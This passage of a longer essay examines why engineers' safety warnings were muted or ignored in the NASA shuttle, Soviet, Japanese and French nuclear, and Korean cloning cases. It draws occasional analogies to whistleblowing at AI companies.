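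Bob Page, the analysts' chairman, asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit, and engineers assessing the damage made their own requests. The head of the mission management team stopped the effort after finding no formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers were then in much the same position as Lund had been, because they could not get the images without first showing that the damage was serious, which they needed the images to do.

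Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, emailed four days into the flight to ask if the crew had been told to inspect the wing. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists his unanswered email among eight missed opportunities. After managers turned down the request for images, he wrote a message calling the decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, later explaining that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

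Rocha had therefore warned about the danger without saying how alarmed he was. In a survey that asked whether he had raised his concern, he would count as having spoken up. Like Boisjoly, he stopped when going further would have meant challenging managers who had already decided.

Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers' concerns were outweighed by management's belief that foam could not endanger the shuttle and by the need to stay on schedule. It also described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew.

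The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found fairly concrete evidence of schedule pressure. NASA wanted to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by a fixed date, which the board called an "artificial requirement". Months before the accident, this goal had encouraged managers to keep flying after foam struck another shuttle. SpaceRef reports that staff received a screen saver about the deadline. Some of the board's conclusions closely resemble Vaughan's, but they are not independent confirmation because, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she took part in the inquiry.

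### National prestige, budget and schedule

The Challenger flight carried a schoolteacher and had a large television audience. Rumours spread afterwards that politicians had wanted the shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address. The Rogers Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the launch decision, and all of them swore that nobody outside had pressured them. The commission also found no plan for a broadcast linking the crew to the speech.

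This is good evidence against a telephone call from the White House, but weaker evidence against the pressure of prestige in general, which a manager can feel without a call. In the testimony the commission quotes about the night before the launch, though, people argued about data, launch rules and the calendar, and nobody mentioned a foreign rival or the country's reputation.

The evidence on budget and schedule is much stronger. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but nine flights in 1985 had already strained the agency. Officials cut $83.3 million from a $285.3 million requirement that covered shuttle spare parts. Before Challenger's last flight, workers took 45 parts for it from other shuttles.

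Politics did affect whether managers listened to staff on a less dangerous matter. NASA made late changes that disrupted training and planning, including adding a senator and a congressman to two flights. Leonard Nicholson, a manager in Houston, testified that his staff had complained about such changes, but that the political advantages outweighed their objections. This is the closest the commission came to showing that a programme's public importance weakened a warning, though the warning was about overwork and distraction rather than a particular fault.

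The Apollo programme suggests that prestige alone does not explain the shuttle accidents. Apollo had a Soviet rival and a presidential deadline, but the commission held up its safety procedures as a model of thoroughness, even though a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Apollo also had far more money relative to its goals. Prestige may be more dangerous when a government wants a triumph but won't pay for the time and testing it needs.

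In the shuttle's case, prestige and budget are hard to separate. NASA had promoted a vehicle that would make spaceflight "routine and economical", and that promise helped to justify both its funding and its flight rate. Admitting that the boosters were still experimental would have threatened both the programme's image and its finances. Ordinary hierarchy may also explain much of what happened, since airline crews softened and ignored warnings with no national programme at stake. The inquiries' findings support schedule pressure as a cause, but do not show how much of that pressure came from national pride.

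### NASA's dissent process after the shuttle

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority, meaning engineers who could judge safety without answering to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that each gets its authority from the head of the agency, through a line separate from programme management.

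They also oversee formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that a person judges not to be in NASA's best interests, and important enough for higher managers to review promptly. The dissenter can take it up one level at a time, as far as the administrator who runs the agency. An older guide, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, required the person to specifically ask NASA to record and resolve the dissent, not just prefer another option.

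Such a process would have let Boisjoly appeal at 11 pm, if a contractor's employee could use it. It would also have helped Rocha by making it normal procedure to appeal over his managers' heads. But both men would still have had to formally oppose their superiors, with little time. According to the older guide, dissent has led to safety improvements in numerous cases. However, *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, finds few public success stories from dissent channels at American agencies in general, though warnings that succeed inside an agency would seldom become public.

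In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. Its propulsion system malfunctioned, and the astronauts remained in space for months. NASA released a 311-page investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the category it had used for Challenger and Columbia. *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* quotes a letter from the administrator, Jared Isaacman, who wrote that the most troubling failure was one of "decision-making and leadership", not hardware. He promised to hold leaders accountable but did not say how.

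The investigators found technical faults as well as "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA report reveals the failures that left two astronauts stranded*. Michael Roberto, who studied Columbia with Amy Edmondson, writes in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) that many of the problems that made it hard for experts to express dissent in 2003 seem to have recurred. This suggests that a formal channel does not by itself change how managers treat bad news. NASA's openness in investigating a close call is also encouraging.

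The dispute over Artemis II, a mission to carry four astronauts around the Moon, concerned a danger that NASA had already recognised. The heat shield of its uncrewed predecessor, Artemis I, had lost chunks of charred material during re-entry. NASA's engineers concluded that trapped gas had broken the material away. They decided to keep the same type of shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. One person quoted by Scientific American (2026) said that NASA could make a different shield, but that fitting it would have delayed the mission further.

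In January 2026, Isaacman invited two former astronauts who had doubts about Orion's heat shield, Charles Camarda and Danny Olivas, to a meeting that lasted more than three hours. According to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, Isaacman began by saying that he accepted the decision to fly as planned, and he made NASA's experts available for questions. Olivas came to support the decision, but Camarda did not. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda writes that Isaacman declared the decision final and that he himself was not allowed to present his case. Camarda also published an open letter, so his warning reached the public as well as Isaacman, who had the most power to act on it, but NASA kept its plan.

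Camarda no longer worked for NASA, so this did not test the agency's formal dissent process, but it does show a weakness at the top of that process. An employee's final appeal is to the administrator, a political appointee who answers for the success of a national programme. That appeal may offer little hope once the administrator has publicly backed the decision. An AI company whose reporting channel ended with its chief executive would have the same problem.

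A safe landing does not show whether the critics of such a decision were right. If a heat shield had a 5% chance of failing, the crew would still come home 19 times out of 20. The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 of its flights before Challenger's last launch.

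## Nuclear power as a national project in the Soviet Union, Japan and France

Governments in the Soviet Union, Japan and France presented nuclear power as a national achievement, but an engineer who found a fault faced very different conditions in each country. Soviet reactor designers worked for a closed ministry that ran its own restricted towns. In Japan, private companies owned most of the reactors, and the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In France, a state company with secure jobs and strong unions ran most of the country's reactors.

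### How pressing the shutdown button could raise the power

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a test on its fourth reactor. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and seconds later the reactor exploded. It was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built.

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite help sustain the reaction, and water flowing past the fuel carries the heat away. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so the reaction speeds up where steam or graphite replaces it.

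Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, later described in Nuclear Engineering International how lowering the rods could raise the power:

1. Each rod had an absorbing section with 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the channel while the rod was up.
2. When operators raised a rod all the way, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with about 1.25 metres of water above and below.
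3. As the rod began to descend, the absorber entered the top of the core and slowed the reaction there. The graphite pushed water out of the bottom, where the reaction sped up.
4. If the reaction was strongest near the bottom, the second effect was larger. For about three seconds, lowering the rod raised the power.
5. The extra heat turned more of the cooling water to steam, which raised the power further.

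Rods that were already partly lowered counteracted this effect, so the danger arose when operators had raised nearly all of them. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Investigators told the country's leaders that there were only six to eight during the test (*Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, 1986). The operators thought the limit existed to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that with fewer rods in the core, the emergency shutdown could make the reactor's power rise uncontrollably.

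A court convicted Dyatlov over the accident, so he had reason to blame the design, but international experts broadly agree with him about the rods. In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, relied on Soviet evidence and mostly blamed the operators. It revised this view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. The group could not say for certain what started the surge, but thought the descending rods had probably been decisive. It still criticised the operators, particularly for changing the test plan on the spot.

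### Who knew about the rods

Soviet engineers had known about the fault for more than two years. They measured it in late 1983 while starting up two reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the one at Chernobyl that later exploded. On 23 December 1983, the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction in some conditions. It added that a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Among other measures, the institute proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many the operators could raise fully.

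The institute that had designed the reactor wrote its own letter of warning on 2 February 1984. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation, whose mailing list includes the directors of four nuclear plants, among them Viktor Bryukhanov at Chernobyl.

However, the letter's wording was reassuring. It called the effect "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made, and noted that nobody had seen it when all the rods dropped together. The measured effect of a single manually controlled rod was also tiny, about 1% of the threshold beyond which a reactor's power can multiply within a fraction of a second.

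The designers recommended that operators fully raise no more than 150 rods. If 150 rods each added 1% of the threshold, the total would be one and a half times the threshold. This is only a rough illustration, because rods affect one another and the partly lowered ones would have the opposite effect. But it shows why someone needed to calculate what would happen when all the rods moved at once. A later Soviet inquiry, printed with INSAG-7, concluded that the designers had apparently never estimated the consequences, and that the limit of 150 would not have removed the danger.

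The chief designer never imposed the limit. The IAEA's advisers describe a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and write that the matter was apparently forgotten. NASA's engineers similarly came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals, except that here the people who had accepted the risk were not the people operating the machine. Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he had not known why the 15-rod restriction existed. He may never have read the letter, or he may have read it without connecting it to his operators' instructions.

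Bryukhanov, the director of the Chernobyl plant, might have learned from an earlier accident. In 1975 a fuel channel failed at an RBMK near Leningrad and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But according to the Soviet inquiry, the members of a government commission understood that the design was at fault and proposed work on a better emergency shutdown system. Nobody carried out the proposals. Bryukhanov said that he and his staff had not known that Leningrad had had problems similar to their own.

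Other people raised broader concerns about the reactor or the plant:

- Vladimir Volkov, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, sent his superiors memoranda about the RBMK's faults before the accident, by later accounts, and they did not act on them.
- The KGB, the Soviet security service, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a report on poor construction at Chernobyl in February 1979, which appears in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986).
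- A KGB officer in Moscow, Samoylov (1983), called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous in the country, partly because engineers could not practically add a protective shell around the reactors.
- Two government inspectors reported serious problems with the reactor type after visiting Chernobyl in 1983, according to Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016). After the accident, a court convicted one of them, Yuri Laushkin.

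There is less evidence that the authorities punished people for warnings. Russian Life quotes the historian David Marples as writing that at least one official lost his job for drawing attention to the RBMK's defects, but the quotation gives no name or date. Laushkin's conviction came after the disaster and does not show that he was punished for his warning. A few dismissals could still have frightened many people into silence.

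### Secrecy and pride in the Soviet industry

INSAG-7 partly blames the Chernobyl accident on inadequate exchange of safety information, both among operators and between operators and designers. Its conclusions also criticise the unsafe design, the operators' conduct, and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production, but they do not mention secrecy.

"Inadequate exchange" understates some of what happened. The government gave a misleading cause for the Leningrad accident, and the 1984 letter used post-box numbers to hide which institutes had sent and received it. Secrecy made it harder for one plant to learn from another. But it does not explain everything, because the letter about the rods was addressed to Chernobyl's own director. He needed a clear instruction for his operators, but the letter described a technical matter that the designers were already handling.

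Concealment is easier to establish after the accident. Savranskaya (2020) points out in *Top Secret Chernobyl* that the Politburo knew by July 1986 that the reactor's design was at fault. Yet in Vienna that August, the Soviet delegation blamed the operators and did not reveal the problem with the control rods. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who led the later Soviet inquiry, told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute had examined 13 possible explanations that spring and accepted only one, that the descending control rods started the power surge. The institute then prepared the Vienna report.

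Steinberg suspects that the ministry persuaded the government to hide the true causes in order to save the industry's reputation, though he has no document to prove it. An exchange at the Politburo meeting makes his suspicion plausible. Alexander Meshkov, the ministry's deputy head, insisted that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, accused him of defending his professional pride, and Meshkov replied that he was defending "the pride of the nuclear energy industry".

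Pride may also have discouraged people from looking for danger before the accident, and a plant operator who believed the reactors were safe would have had no concern to withhold. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo that everybody seemed to have been influenced by the industry's heavily advertised safety. *Chernobyl Notebook* (Medvedev, 1989), a former nuclear engineer's account, documents public claims that Soviet reactors were perfectly safe. According to separate Politburo notes (Soviet Politburo, 1986), Gorbachev complained that experts had promised safety for 30 years and expected to be looked on as gods.

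Economic pressure was at least as important. Steinberg explains that the government wanted nuclear power so it could export more oil and gas. Soviet factories could not produce enough of the large steel vessels that another reactor type needed, but they could easily make parts for the RBMK. Chernobyl's director received double pay for meeting his electricity quota. The Soviet inquiry found that the RBMK's designers had designed it to avoid a rapid full shutdown in most emergencies, because the grid depended heavily on such plants.

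Even the highest-ranking experts could be ignored. Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, had warned against building nuclear plants close to cities. A Politburo member recalled that ministry leaders considered this unsubstantiated, and somebody had dismissed the warning in a memo as not an official opinion. The warning did not concern the fault in Dollezhal's own reactor, but it was dismissed even though his rank gave him far more protection than an ordinary engineer had.

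Steinberg's inquiry shows how much more people would say once an official body was willing to listen. He proposed it to the new nuclear regulator in 1989, under Gorbachev's policy of greater openness. His chairman agreed but warned of serious political consequences. The two institutes responsible for the reactor refused to hand over data, so Steinberg used evidence held by the Supreme Court. *Cernobylis katastrofos anatomija* (Kopčinskis and Šteinbergas, 2012), the Lithuanian edition of a book he wrote with another senior nuclear official, describes the suppression of criticism of the RBMK. Yet Steinberg told the magazine that specialists inside the same ministry had produced most of the important research on the accident's causes, and that many of them helped him willingly. They were often the same people who had worked there before 1986. Their chance of being heard had changed more than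 their knowledge, and the disaster had made the fault very hard to deny.

### Kei Sugaoka's report to Japan's regulator

Japan treated nuclear power as national policy, especially after the 1973 oil crisis, but left private companies to build and run most of the plants. The largest of these companies, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owned Fukushima Daiichi.

Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector, worked at that plant for the American manufacturer General Electric. In 1989 he found cracks in a steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. He was then ordered to cut footage of cracks from a video for the regulator, according to a CBS News report quoted in Reuters Events' *Tokyo Electric Power has a history of mismanagement and serious safety lapses*. For some time he did not speak up.

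He no longer worked for General Electric when he wrote to the government in a letter dated 3 July 2000. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reports that he gave his real name and address, and that officials told TEPCO the next day to check for irregular reports. TEPCO answered within hours that it could not confirm any problem. An inspection in September found nothing, and in December the officials again asked TEPCO to investigate. They had also given the company his name, against government policy, while publicly claiming that protecting his identity was their priority.

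The public learned of the falsified inspections only in August 2002. According to NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, officials had done almost nothing about the case for two years. The officials said they had needed time to protect the informant and had been unsure whether they had the right to investigate. The second reason is more believable, since they had told TEPCO who the informant was. TEPCO's president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

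Sugaoka's warning eventually worked, but he had less to lose than an insider because he had already left and TEPCO could not easily damage his career at the plant. The New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan's Nuclear Collusion* (2011) describes it as fitting that an outsider exposed such an insular industry. Anyone still working at the plant would have learned that the regulator might pass on an informant's name and ask the company to investigate itself. In the model from the first section, this raises C and lowers h for every later informant.

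### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

TEPCO's own engineers did warn management about tsunamis. In 2002, government seismologists concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including near Fukushima. In March 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary used this assessment to calculate that the water could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

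In June the engineers presented the estimate to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive. At the end of July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method further instead of starting to build defences. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, later testified in court that he had not expected this decision and that the strength had gone out of him. He and his colleagues went along with it. TEPCO told the regulator about the estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the site several metres deep and knocked out the power that cooled the reactors, three of which melted down.

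TEPCO's decision to wait was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Experts disagreed about the 2002 assessment, and nobody had a record of that kind of earthquake off Fukushima. The seismologists had put the chance of one somewhere along the trench at about 20% over 30 years, or roughly 2% over three years, and the chance near Fukushima was lower still. An executive could reasonably think that a few years of study carried little risk. But even without building a huge sea wall, TEPCO could have made important rooms watertight or put backup power on higher ground in the meantime.

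In October 2012 TEPCO admitted that it had played down the tsunami risk because it feared the political, financial and reputational consequences (Yahoo News, *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk*, 2012). It described a "latent fear" that it would have to shut the plant until it had put further safety measures in place. The reputation at stake was mainly that of the company and of nuclear power. TEPCO mentioned no foreign rival, and money and local opposition would have made a shutdown unwelcome even if nobody had thought of the plant as a national project. TEPCO also wrote the admission after the disaster, when it was trying to regain public trust and had a reason to sound contrite.

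By the end of 2025, Japanese courts had cleared the executives of criminal and civil liability. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, a district court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to be liable.

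A court asks whether the evidence in 2008 was strong enough to create a legal duty, but an engineer may want a cheap precaution long before the evidence is that strong. An acquittal therefore does not mean that waiting was wise, though it may affect later decisions. An executive who receives an uncertain warning now knows that sending it for further study can be a successful defence, and an engineer may conclude that a tentative estimate will not persuade anyone to act.

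### Japanese culture or Japanese institutions

Japan's parliament set up its own commission on the accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former science adviser to the government. In his introduction to the English version of the commission's 2012 report, Kurokawa called the disaster "made in Japan". He traced its causes to conventions such as obedience, reluctance to question authority, and loyalty to the group. He wrote that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had held the same posts.

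Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studied Japan, objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture spreads responsibility across everybody and so excuses the people who made the decisions. The commission's own findings support much of his argument. It called the accident man-made and described a regulator that had come under the influence of the companies it was supposed to oversee. The regulator was also part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Organisations in other countries can have the same conflict of interest.

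The tsunami estimate also weakens the cultural explanation. TEPCO's engineers told an executive something he did not want to hear. Deference may explain why they stopped after he had decided, but Roger Boisjoly and Rodney Rocha did much the same at American organisations. Another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, had built its Onagawa plant on ground almost 15 metres above the sea after one of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, pressed for protection against large tsunamis. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's centre and shut down safely. Both companies shared a national culture, so that culture cannot explain the difference between them.

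Japan replaced its regulator in 2012 with the more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and a recent case gives some idea of what changed. In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that Chubu Electric, which was seeking permission to restart its Hamaoka plant, had selected data to understate the plant's earthquake risk. According to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*, the NRA questioned the company repeatedly from May onwards but kept the case confidential so that it could protect the whistleblower and investigate carefully. The company admitted the misconduct in December. *Japanese nuclear power company falsified earthquake data* (van Evert, 2026) reports that the NRA then halted its review of the restart.

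That took 11 months, compared with about 25 months between Sugaoka's letter and the public announcement. More importantly, the NRA apparently kept the informant's identity secret. Japanese culture cannot have changed very much in the meantime, so the contrast supports Curtis. But the disaster had also made the public and regulators trust power companies far less, and we cannot tell from one well-handled report how many other people kept quiet.

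### The French dispute over cracked components

In France, dissent over reactors could sound patriotic. The historian Gabrielle Hecht describes in *The Radiance of France* (1998) how engineers and officials after the Second World War presented a French reactor design as a way to restore the country's greatness. The Atomic Energy Commission connected the reactors with military and diplomatic independence, while many people at Électricité de France (EDF), the nationalised power company, cared more about cheap public electricity. When the government gave up the French design for an American one in 1969, unions protested partly in the name of national independence.

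France greatly expanded its nuclear programme after the oil crisis. The manufacturer Framatome built the new reactors under an American licence. In September 1979, six months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the union confederation CFDT publicised cracks in some of Framatome's components, including the thick plates that hold the steam generators' tubes and the nozzles where pipes join the reactor vessel. The CFDT and the larger CGT together opposed loading fuel into new reactors at Gravelines, on the North Sea coast, and Tricastin, in the Rhône valley.

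The unions had a practical reason to object before the reactors started, because running a reactor makes its components radioactive and much harder and more dangerous for workers to inspect or repair. EDF and the government maintained that the cracks were not an immediate danger and that the reactors could start. An AI developer can face a similar choice before releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because it cannot recall every copy afterwards.

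Three things made the unions' campaign possible. The unions did not answer to the companies' managers, so an executive could not order them to stop. French law protected the right to strike, and a 1946 statute gave EDF's permanent staff unusually secure jobs, though it did not cover Framatome's employees. The unions also had members across the nuclear industry who could recognise technical problems and leave the organisation to speak about them. An employee who told a union about a crack could stay out of public view, whereas Sugaoka became the public face of his warning.

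The unions were also hard to portray as enemies of the national project. The CGT supported nuclear power, and the CFDT objected to the speed and manner of its expansion more than to the technology. They resembled the loyal dissenters in Packer's research, who challenge a decision because they think it will harm their own group.

Despite the unions' campaign, the government allowed fuel loading to go ahead, and both reactors began supplying electricity in 1980. The unions did make the cracks a public issue and put pressure on EDF to monitor them, although safety officials might have required monitoring anyway. Neither reactor vessel has failed since, so the authorities may have been right that the cracks were tolerable, but decades of safe operation do not show that they had enough evidence to be confident in 1979.

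Sezin Topçu, a historian and sociologist of science, gives reason not to idealise French openness. *La France nucléaire* (2013) traces how the state and the industry came to handle criticism by managing public information and drawing critics into official discussions, while keeping control of the main decisions. On this account, a government can hear a great deal of dissent and still build what it planned. The unions spoke out in 1979, but doing so did not give them power over those decisions.

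### What separates the three countries

The main conditions for dissent differed less neatly than the countries' reputations suggest:

| | Soviet Union before 1986 | Japan before 2011 | France in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The state hid the causes of accidents even from other plants | Companies hid some faults from the regulator | Companies and officials controlled technical information, but unions publicised some of it |
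| Regulator | A weak state committee, created in 1983 | Part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Part of the industry ministry |
| Job security | Stable jobs, but the state controlled the whole industry | Usually strong for permanent staff, weaker for contractors | Strong at EDF, weaker at suppliers |
| Outside allies | Very few | Journalists, campaigners and courts, with little access to the plants | National unions, journalists and an anti-nuclear movement |

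None of the three countries had an independent regulator at the time, so regulatory independence cannot explain why French workers publicised a fault before the reactors started. Job security is also a weak explanation, since only 3.3% of Chernobyl's staff left in a year and large Japanese companies rarely dismissed permanent employees. Employees with secure jobs can still miss a promotion or lose their colleagues' goodwill, and may see no point in speaking when nobody outside will listen.

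The clearest difference is that French employees had powerful allies who understood the technology and did not depend on the company's approval. This fits the model, because such allies make a warning less risky for the person who gives it and more likely to be heard. But they did not give the unions a veto. In all three countries, nuclear workers got a technical concern to people with power, but the warning did not stop the decision it was meant to stop. Sugaoka's warning came closest, because TEPCO eventually closed its reactors for inspection, though only years after it had hidden the cracks.

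Three countries are too few to separate the possible causes. Four conditions, each either favourable or unfavourable, can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover at most three of them. The faults also differed in how easy they were to recognise. Anyone can understand that a crack in a reactor is dangerous, but the danger from the rods was clear only to someone who considered unusual operating conditions. Historians also know about these cases because a disaster or public dispute drew attention to them, so warnings that engineers withheld or managers quietly heeded are missing.

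The comparison is weakest on the effect of national pride. All three governments celebrated nuclear power, so pride cannot explain the differences between them, and there is no country without it to compare them with. Finland might be a useful addition, since it bought Soviet reactors for its Loviisa plant and fitted them with Western control systems. Valery Legasov, who presented the Soviet report in Vienna, told the Politburo that an international meeting in March 1986 had judged Loviisa the best nuclear station in the world. But the ranking measured how well the plant ran. Researchers would have to compare internal warnings from Loviisa and Soviet plants to learn whether Loviisa's engineers spoke more freely about reactors that were not a national achievement.

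## Histories of South Korean cloning research and Chinese high-speed rail

In the 2000s South Korea tried to lead the world in cloning research, and China tried to do the same in high-speed rail. A South Korean doctor exposed a national hero at the height of his fame, with help from television journalists and anonymous scientists. In China, a former railway official told the press that a minister had exaggerated how fast trains could safely run, but only after the minister had lost his job.

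### Hwang Woo-suk's claims

In February 2004 Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, announced in the journal Science that his team had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Researchers make such an embryo by removing the nucleus from a human egg, replacing it with the nucleus of another person's body cell, and letting the egg develop for a few days. Stem cells from the embryo can turn into many kinds of tissue. Because they carry the other person's DNA, that person's immune system should be less likely to reject tissue grown from them. In May 2005 Hwang claimed to have made 11 more sets of stem cells, this time matched to patients.

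Hwang soon became a national symbol in every sense described in the first section. The government funded his work and named him the country's first "Supreme Scientist", and the post office issued a stamp showing a man rising from a wheelchair. Salmon recalls in *Meltdown of a science-fiction hero* that admirers called him "The Pride of Korea". Rival laboratories in Britain and the United States were pursuing the same result.

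### Ryu Young-joon's tip to a broadcaster

Ryu Young-joon had worked in Hwang's laboratory and was the second author of the 2004 paper. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*, he removed his name from the 2005 paper. He had left the team, and it did not make sense to him that Hwang had achieved so much. In June 2005 he emailed "PD Notebook", an investigative programme broadcast by MBC.

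The producers admitted they did not understand the finer points of stem cell research, and they spent months checking the story. Their first broadcast, in November, made the narrower accusation that Hwang had used eggs from women on his staff, and he admitted it within days. Using their eggs is an ethical problem because a junior researcher may find it hard to refuse her boss.

Much of the public nevertheless turned on the programme. Tens of thousands of people posted angry comments, and crowds demonstrated outside MBC's offices. Viewers complained to its advertisers, and 11 of the programme's 12 advertisements disappeared, according to Daum's *In 2005, science world's biggest scandal unravels in Seoul*. MBC took the programme off the air.

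The reporters had also given their critics a legitimate complaint. The Scientist's *Human embryo cloning, stem cell research--and journalism--in Korea* notes that some of the people they interviewed accused them of threats and lies. Someone who takes a warning to a journalist can't control how the journalist behaves, and the public may dismiss a true story because of the journalist's misconduct.

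A survey that Youn analysed in the Korea Journal found widespread sympathy for putting the national interest above scientific ethics or the trustworthiness of the press. But once the evidence of fraud was clear, most South Koreans stopped supporting Hwang within a few months, and only a small group kept protesting.

### The anonymous checks

The evidence came from the Biological Research Information Center (BRIC), a website where young biologists discussed their work. Early on 5 December, an anonymous user pointed out that the 2005 paper contained duplicated photographs that were supposed to show different sets of cells.

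Two days later, another post questioned the paper's DNA tests. Hwang's team had printed a graph for each patient and another for the matching stem cells. If the cells were real clones, the peaks in both graphs should have been in the same positions, with slight differences in height and background noise because the tests were separate. Some pairs looked too much alike, as if somebody had tested one sample and used the result twice.

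The 2004 paper also came under suspicion. Heise's *Korean Cloning Hero Deconstructed Online* describes a post showing that the paper's photograph of a cloned stem cell matched a picture of an ordinary stem cell in another journal.

The BRIC users did not need access to Hwang's laboratory, his permission or a job in his field, because he had published the figures himself. They could stay anonymous because readers could compare the figures for themselves. An engineer at an AI company who has a worrying test result is in a much weaker position. If the company has not published the test, outsiders have to trust either her or her employer.

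Hwang's defence then collapsed. On 15 December, one of his collaborators appeared on MBC, and Korean media reported that Hwang had admitted to a colleague that the data were fabricated. The next day, *Science* announced that Hwang had asked to withdraw the 2005 paper (Pincock, *Hwang requests Science retraction*). On 10 January 2006, Seoul National University announced that Hwang had no cloned human stem cells. Its panel called what he had done "a grave act that damages the foundations of science" (quoted in Walsh, *South Korea*). Prosecutors charged him that May, and a court later convicted him of embezzlement.

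The Scientist stresses that journalists exposed the fraud after journals, reviewers, regulators and ethics committees had all missed it. The journalists did begin the investigation and draw attention to the papers, but they had already lost their programme when the BRIC users showed what was wrong with the papers, using evidence that other scientists could check.

### What it cost Ryu

Somebody leaked Ryu's identity online after the first broadcast, according to BioEdge's *Korean stem cell fraud in technicolour*. Hwang's supporters threatened Ryu, and he and his family hid for six months. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Proteção a quem denuncia* (2014) reports that he also had to leave his hospital job, although he no longer worked for Hwang. Hwang, meanwhile, accused junior researchers of creating the fake clones.

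Ryu did not speak publicly about his role for eight years. After he did so in a December 2013 blog post and an interview with Nature, he received both support and abuse, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, an American bioethics group. He told the Associated Press that the consequences still weighed on him but he did not regret what he had done. He became a professor of pathology. Kang (2023), in *Whistleblower recalls price paid for revealing Hwang Woo-suk's scientific misconduct*, found no telephone in his office and describes him preparing for another dispute with Hwang.

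The university confirmed within seven months of Ryu's email that he was right, but he still suffered heavily for speaking up. In the model from the first section, C does not fall to zero when the warning proves correct. Part of the harm to Ryu came from strangers, and an employer's promise not to retaliate could not have restrained them.

### What carries over from a case of fraud

Ryu exposed fabricated data and the improper use of eggs, not a machine that might fail. Hwang's papers could have led to physical harm if doctors had treated patients based on them, but the fake clones caused no fatal accident. The case is therefore stronger evidence of how a country treats someone who accuses a national hero of misconduct than of how managers weigh an uncertain safety problem.

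Fraud is also easier to judge once the evidence is public, because nobody can defend a copied photograph as a reasonable risk. The engineer's managers in the earlier example might honestly believe that her test is faulty, and they might be right. Still, Ryu's position at the start was closer to hers than it now appears. He suspected fraud because he knew the work, but he needed other people to find proof.

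Hwang's fame made it more dangerous for Ryu to accuse him, because millions of people felt that an attack on Hwang was an attack on the country. But it also helped Ryu, because it made the story worth months of a television team's time and gave many young scientists a reason to check the photographs. A similar fraud by an obscure researcher might have gone unnoticed for much longer. South Korean scientists could also appeal to the national interest by arguing that it was better for the country if they found the fraud before foreigners did.

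### Liu Zhijun and the race for speed

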